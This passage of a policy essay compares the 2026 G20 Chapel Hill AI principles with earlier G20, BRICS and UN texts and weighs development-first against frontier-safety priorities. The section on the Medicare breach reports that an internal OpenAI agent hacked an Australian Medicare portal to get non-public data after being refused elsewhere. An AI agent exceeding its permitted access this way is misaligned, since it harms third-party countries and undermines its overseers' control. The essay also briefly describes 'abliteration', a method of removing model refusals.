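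Ministers also agreed to consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when they assess a regulation. This is the best argument in the text, because regulators have a standing reason to be too cautious. If a faulty AI system injures a patient, there is a victim and probably an inquiry, but if a good system arrives three years late, the patients it would have helped never learn of it and no official gets the blame.

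The argument is stronger in poor countries than in rich ones. A hospital with six radiologists loses little by waiting for software that reads scans, but a district with none may lose a great deal. Someone who puts development first should take this seriously, because a heavy approval process copied from the EU could keep useful tools from the people with the fewest alternatives.

The remaining principles are about moving inventions from the laboratory to the market. Governments would fund basic research to draw in private money, buy new products early to create demand, and set up "regulatory sandboxes", supervised trials in which a company is exempt from selected rules. The results would inform permanent regulation.

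Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further than the ministers. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes his advice to "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm", and to make companies responsible for developing AI safely. The principles, by contrast, allow for "appropriate risk management". Bloomberg also reported that the principles call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, but the published text has no such clause.

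### Public services and skills

The Chapel Hill statement has a practical section on AI in government. Ministers aim to pick promising uses in areas such as health, education and disaster management, run pilots, measure the results and expand the pilots that work. They also list what a government needs first, including good data, computing power, trained staff and "transparent institutional accountability". Measuring pilots before paying for more is sensible for a country with a tight budget. South Africa's task force had also supported public-sector AI.

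On skills, the G20 (2026) adopted nine "AI Prosperity Objectives", which cover apprenticeships, AI literacy for teachers and other workers, and employer-funded training. One objective would give students access to high-performance computing through industry-funded doctorates and research placements. Companies and universities support the objectives through a separate AI Prosperity Compact. The objectives and the compact are voluntary, like the AI for Africa Initiative, and the objectives specify no funding amounts, but the compact does include the companies that own the computers.

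### Where the American case is weak

Relying on existing regulators works only if a country has competent ones. Even within the G20, the 2024 survey of public services found gaps in oversight, and many poorer countries have fewer resources. Telling a health ministry to use its existing powers doesn't help if it can't test a diagnostic system. Such countries need to build capacity before the innovation-first approach can work there, but the principles leave this to voluntary cooperation in the last of their 24 points.

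The host's conduct also weakens the argument. The Chapel Hill ministers encouraged all members to "promote access to secure and trustworthy AI models". In June, less than three months earlier, the US government had temporarily barred foreign access to two of the American company Anthropic's models, which Bloomberg noted also affected close European allies. Lutnick also said at the meeting that he saw no reason to ease restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. There may be good security reasons for both policies, but a government that builds its hospitals or tax office around American models risks losing them at short notice, and faster adoption increases that risk.

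Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported tensions within the administration too, between the Commerce Department and the White House technology office, the two hosts of the meeting.

### What disappeared and what survived

The table compares the two Cape Town statements with the three Chapel Hill texts.

| Subject | Cape Town, September 2025 | Chapel Hill, September 2026 |
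|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Both UN resolutions on AI welcomed | Not mentioned |
| Rights | Human rights, throughout | "Fundamental freedoms", privacy and data protection |
| Digital divides | A commitment to close them | Not mentioned, though the opening refers to "different levels of development" |
| Developing countries | A meaningful part in global AI governance, and help with capacity | Named once, on capacity to run intellectual property systems |
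| Africa | AI for Africa Initiative | Not mentioned |
| Technology transfer | Supported, on voluntary and mutually agreed terms | Involuntary transfer requirements listed among barriers to trade |
| Computing power | Cooperation on facilities, and access for African countries | A condition for good public services, and a resource for students |
| Payment for creative work | "Fair remuneration" | "Fair and appropriate remuneration" |

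The ministers at Chapel Hill also left out diverse languages, biased systems, deepfakes and AI's environmental effects. Perhaps the most telling change was on technology transfer, which the chair in Cape Town described as something to encourage and the ministers at Chapel Hill mentioned only as something governments might wrongly demand. The two positions are compatible in law, because the G20 had never supported compulsory transfer. The ministers listed such demands as barriers alongside "unnecessary data localization mandates", rules that require companies to store data inside a country. Some governments regard these rules as part of digital sovereignty.

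Sovereignty became more prominent at Chapel Hill, where the G20 ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", but its meaning narrowed. South Africa's task force had used the word for capability as well as the right to regulate, and wanted Africa to have AI systems of its own. At Chapel Hill, it mainly meant that each government writes its own policy, which a country can do while renting every model it uses. This narrower meaning fits well with Kratsios's rejection of global governance.

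The term "supply chains" also changed meaning. South Africa's agenda had used it to examine the people and places that AI draws on, whereas the Chapel Hill pillar on supply chains is about keeping goods moving, through more diverse suppliers, private investment and fewer permits.

The American text still supports some development goals. Ministers supported "capacity building" and "voluntary technology partnerships" that take account of countries' different stages of technological development. They also backed local innovation ecosystems and domestic technological capabilities, and the skills objectives recommend investing in connectivity, data and computing resources. A Brazilian or Indian negotiator could find much of the practical agenda there. But the text no longer includes the claim that inequality between countries is the problem AI governance exists to solve, or any suggestion that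 richer members owe the others something.

### Who agreed, and why

Lutnick said that "we had all 20 countries agree", and the US Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes him describing "a historic moment of unity". But the United States had excluded South Africa from G20 meetings on its territory. Three weeks after the Chapel Hill meeting, the South African foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said he was disappointed that other members had not spoken up about the exclusion, according to Channel Africa's *Minister criticises G20 silence over SA's exclusion from US meetings*. Lamola said South Africa would not turn up uninvited or press others to boycott, and was ready to take part if the United States changed its mind.

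Lutnick's number may still be accurate, since the G20 has 21 members and leaving out South Africa makes 20. The text was also issued only on behalf of the "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill". The African Union did send a commissioner, so Africa had a representative when its name was dropped from the text.

China agreed to the statement while publicly arguing for much that it lacks. Its vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, told the meeting that the UN should be the main channel for AI standards and that open source can help close the digital divide, and he called for a global governance system based on multilateralism, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (*二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行*, 2026). His remarks don't explain why China accepted a text that doesn't mention the UN, but the text doesn't prevent China from pursuing these goals elsewhere.

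India's technology ministry largely repeated the American summary of the outcome, according to TelecomTalk (2026). The ministry also said that its minister, Jitin Prasada, had used the trip to seek more American investment in India's semiconductor programme and propose closer cooperation on AI technology, including safeguards. India also joined an American-led effort on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. These aims suggest that India had good reason to avoid a dispute over the wording of a non-binding statement.

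Brazil's reasons are harder to establish. The sovereignty clause is at least compatible with what Lula had asked for in Johannesburg. Brazil, like every other member, could also sign without changing any law, because the principles apply "in a flexible manner" and under each member's own laws. The European Union therefore did not have to give up its AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, welcomed innovation but told Bloomberg that governments also needed to prepare together for new dangers, including attacks by rogue AI models. Canada had arrived wanting a balance between innovation and "public trust and safety", according to Gizmodo.

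Lutnick had another explanation for the agreement. "People sometimes like to stay out of consensus to make a point," he said, but this time they had kept to the topics on the table. He is partly right, since six subjects with obvious economic appeal are easier to agree on than a theory of global inequality. Consensus is also easier when the host decides who may come and the government most attached to the previous year's agenda is absent.

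### The December summit

The Carolina Principles are due to go to G20 leaders for formal adoption on 14 and 15 December 2026, at President Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami. The United States has left South Africa off the guest list and added Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). It has also not invited the heads of the UN, the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, Fitzgerald and Massoud (2026) reported on 3 December in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*.

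## Does putting development first leave the dangers of advanced AI uncovered?

The G20 and BRICS texts from Maceió to Chapel Hill all use words such as "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy". None of them obliges a developer to check whether a model can break into computer networks, or to warn other countries if it does. Advocates of frontier safety think international efforts should start with obligations of this kind.

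### The case for severe dangers first

Governments and companies put forward much of this case in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration from a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026. Its supporters include LawZero, the research organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the safety group SaferAI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

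In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories say they want to concentrate on two kinds of danger. People could misuse models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and developers could lose control of models that act more and more independently. The signatories write that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, because frontier models cross borders in their development, use and effects.

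The power to prevent such harm, however, is very unevenly spread. A developer can halt a training run or shut down a model in its own data centre, and the companies that signed in Paris promised to have the means to do so. Most governments can do neither, so they depend on a few companies and on the few governments that can give those companies orders.

The argument is also about time. The signatories wrote of "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results". The UN's scientific panel on AI had warned in July that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

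Severe harm may also be irreversible. A country that gets access to AI five years late is worse off for the delay, but it can catch up. It may not recover from an engineered epidemic or a long failure of its power grid, and poor countries have the fewest resources to recover. On this reasoning, preventing severe harm is itself a development policy.

This leads to suspicion of broad forums. When 21 G20 members negotiate one chapter on connectivity, languages, jobs and copyright, they tend to address the strongest models with only a phrase about mitigating risks, which no member has a reason to veto. A smaller group that includes the main developers could at least discuss what to test for.

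### The Medicare breach

A case from Australia shows how a system can harm a country that neither built nor bought it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in parliament.

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, was researching medical spending for OpenAI. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

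OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. The message went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of it only after nine days.

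The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calling the direct implications "minor". The case is therefore good evidence about how such incidents reach other countries, though weak evidence about how bad they can get. The model was not on sale, so Australia could not have protected itself by regulating imports or choosing a different supplier. Only OpenAI knew whose agent it was and could stop it at its source.

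Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN. In November his government announced a safety regulator that could penalise AI companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly". Australia is a rich market that OpenAI wants to keep. A small, poor country could pass the same law but would have much less hope of enforcing it against a foreign company, which is a good argument for placing duties on developers in the countries where they work.

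### The reply: capacity, consent and present harm

The same events support the case for putting development first. Australia has a 24-hour cyber operations centre, and its defence minister said the agencies in charge were among the best in the world. It still learned of the breach from the company, and *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reported that the incident had exposed gaps in the country's defences. But once staff had read the email, they could confirm the flaw and begin to fix it. A ministry without such staff might be unable to act on the same warning.

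Song Haitao, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai and sits on the UN panel, said in Geneva in July that countries of the Global South lack the capacity to evaluate AI systems, audit their safety and set standards because infrastructure and frontier models are so unevenly distributed. He added that the rise of AI agents has widened the gap. Xinhua's Chinese-language report shows that he also praised China's capacity-building at the UN, so he was also promoting a programme. The problem is still real, and the head of the Australian Computer Society asked of the government's plan for independent testing, "Where are those people in the plan?"

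This reply justifies a narrower kind of capacity-building than most of the G20 and BRICS texts describe. Security staff, test laboratories and a contact point that is monitored at weekends would help a government find an intruder. Local-language datasets and school connectivity are worth having, but they don't serve that purpose.

A second reply is that rules need wide consent. If a few rich countries write the safety rules, other countries may see them as a way for the rich ones to keep the technology to themselves, and the American chip restrictions of January 2025 gave them some reason to think so. Developers could also move to countries that never agreed to the rules. Still, the consent of the countries where frontier models are built matters first, because Brazil can't stop a training run in California by signing an agreement.

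The harms AI already causes also matter. Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, told the Geneva meeting that reportedly 99% of deepfakes are sexually suggestive and 96% target women and girls, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). A government facing these harms can reasonably object to a meeting devoted only to engineered pandemics. But the distinction between present and future harms has been less clear since June, because an agent escaping its limits is now a present harm too.

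Some advocates want both development and protection from the dangers of advanced AI. President Julius Maada Bio of Sierra Leone called for more cooperation on frontier AI security and for a greater African voice in governance, according to his office's *Sierra Leone’s President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*. In Brazil, the G20 engagement groups had already combined the two aims in their São Luís Declaration of 2024.

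### Five texts compared

The Cape Town row in the table covers the G20 AI task force's statement. The Johannesburg row covers only the AI section of the leaders' declaration, which the G20 Research Group has published.

| Text | Role of the UN | Capacity-building | Dangers named | Advanced AI | Duty to test models or report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maceió, 2024 | UN resolutions acknowledged | Prominent, with voluntary technology transfer | Wider divides, bias, disinformation, hate speech | Not in the main declaration | None in the main declaration |
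| BRICS, 2025 | "At its core" | Prominent, with access to critical components | Cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation, bias, job losses | Two sentences on AGI, mostly about who controls it | None, though audits for bias |
| Cape Town, 2025 | UN resolutions welcomed | AI for Africa Initiative and policy advice | Deepfakes, disinformation | "Agentic AI", once, in an annex | None |
| Johannesburg, 2025 | "Alongside other relevant existing fora" | AI for Africa Initiative and policy advice | Bias, with general references to safety and privacy | Not mentioned | None |
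| Chapel Hill, 2026 | None | Skills and voluntary cooperation | Unspecified "risks" | Not mentioned | None |

G20 ministers at Chapel Hill dropped the development framing but still didn't make room for frontier safety, which suggests that the framing wasn't what had kept it out. They did encourage "measurement science for AI", which could improve tests of dangerous capabilities. But they mentioned real-world testing as a way to bring products to market, and affirmed that consumers would choose the best models through free competition. Competition rewards models that work well for their buyers but does little for bystanders, such as Australia in June.

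The BRICS leaders, who put development first, at least named cyberattacks and AGI. Among these five texts, the one that dropped the development framing did no more for frontier safety, and arguably did less. The comparison can't show what a host keen on frontier safety would have achieved, because the US government rejected global governance of AI altogether.

### Does one aim crowd out the other?

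The global AI summits are better evidence that one priority can displace another. Britain called the first one, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. Brazil, India and China were among the 28 countries that signed its declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from frontier models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made commitments on frontier safety, and the agenda expanded to include innovation and inclusion. France called the next summit, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI.

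India's AI Impact Summit followed in February 2026. Its declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) has seven themes, one of which is "Secure and Trusted AI". The participants wrote that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important, and they recognised "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration does not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control or frontier models. The final list of 92 endorsers includes the United States, China and Brazil, but not South Africa.

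Attention clearly moved away from severe dangers over those 27 months, but it is less clear that development took their place. The participants in New Delhi only "took note" of a voluntary charter on access to AI resources and promised no money. Their preference for voluntary measures led by industry belongs to the innovation-first view. An equally good explanation for the shift is that governments became less willing to accept obligations of any sort, which hurt efforts on both development and severe dangers.

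Brazil and India signed at Bletchley, so neither had a basic objection to discussing frontier risks. Development and safety work inevitably compete for staff to some extent, because a small foreign ministry has few AI specialists and every summit takes weeks of their time. But some work serves both aims. The Paris signatories want an existing international network on AI measurement to make evaluation methods "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". Training a Kenyan or Brazilian team to run those evaluations would also be capacity-building.

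### Do open models help or endanger poorer countries?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it, because its developer has published the numerical values that determine its behaviour. The BRICS leaders favoured open models, and Song argued in Geneva that open source gives the Global South technical options suited to local needs. Open models also protect users if a foreign government decides to restrict access. When the US government temporarily barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June, users abroad had no copies they could run themselves.

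The danger of publishing a model is that its developer can't recall the copies if someone finds that it is good at attacking hospitals' computers. Users can also strip out the safeguards. Government.nl's text of the Paris Call mentions "abliteration", a technique that alters a model's internal values so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The signatories, who include the open-model companies Mistral AI and Hugging Face, acknowledged this risk but wanted to preserve the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety.

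A poor country that declines to use open models loses their benefits but still faces the danger, since attackers elsewhere will use the models anyway. Keeping a model closed doesn't make others safe either, as the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one.

Open models help defenders more when they have the staff to patch the vulnerabilities found. Information Age reported that in October international security researchers used AI to find vulnerabilities in a popular programming language, and that Australia took several government websites offline to patch them urgently. A country that can't patch quickly gains less from such discoveries and is exposed for longer once attackers know of them.

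The sensible dividing line is a model's capability. The small, specialised open models that the BRICS leaders encouraged mostly carry much less risk than the most powerful general ones. Governments could promote the small models freely and also expect developers to test the strongest ones before publishing them, when it is still possible to hold them back. No G20 or BRICS text in the table makes that distinction.

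### Can the UN act in time?

The BRICS leaders promised to help get two UN bodies running that the General Assembly established in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives all member states a forum to discuss what to do.

By late 2026 the panel had produced one report and the Dialogue had met once. The panel's 40 experts wrote the preliminary report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in three months, which is fast for a body of this kind. They presented it at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Xinhua reported that the meeting ended with calls for an inclusive and collaborative system of governance, but it mentioned no new obligations. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

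The UN treated AI as a safety question as well as a development one. Before the meeting, its news service asked whether AI could benefit everyone without causing "catastrophic harm", in an article published by Global Issues as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres listed safety first among his four priorities, ahead of human rights, capacity and transparency. It would therefore be unfair to accuse governments that put development first of choosing a forum that ignores the danger.

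The main problem is speed, because a forum that meets once a year can't issue warnings about an intrusion that takes an hour. It also can't compel the United States or China, whose disagreements over AI are the subject of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The UN is better suited to slower jobs, such as agreeing on what counts as a serious incident or getting every country to name an office that developers can call. Such an office would have helped Australia, where nobody looked at OpenAI's email for a day and a half.

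### Attempts to bring safety back

The Paris Call was the most specific attempt in late 2026 to put severe risks back on the agenda. Developers committed to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. They were vaguer about incidents, recognising "the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. OpenAI signed five months after its agent entered the Medicare portal, but the text sets no deadline that would have made it tell Australia sooner.

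*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk. China, Google, Meta and the United States did not sign it, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The group lacked several of the parties it most needed and still made only qualified promises, although a small group was supposed to be able to go further than a large one.

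Few developing countries joined. Of the first six governments to sign, only Bahrain was from the Global South. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone then brought the total to nine. Sierra Leone was the only poor country among them, since Bahrain is a rich Gulf state. No BRICS member signed. The list remained open, so countries that hadn't signed did not necessarily oppose the text, but it offers poorer countries little beyond more accessible evaluation methods. In the same week, dozens of countries, including the United Arab Emirates, backed a separate French declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). A safety text can therefore attract many countries when it addresses a harm their voters already recognise.

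On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework, with independent oversight, for managing AI risks, Al Jazeera reported. The May Dialogue would fall halfway through that year, leaving little time to draft anything detailed.

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international AI norms to the G20. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Disclosure and independent checks would fill the empty last column of the table. To get them into a G20 declaration, Britain will need the agreement of the United States, Brazil and India. Brazil and India have spent years asking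 for help with building capacity, which is not among the four subjects Burnham named.
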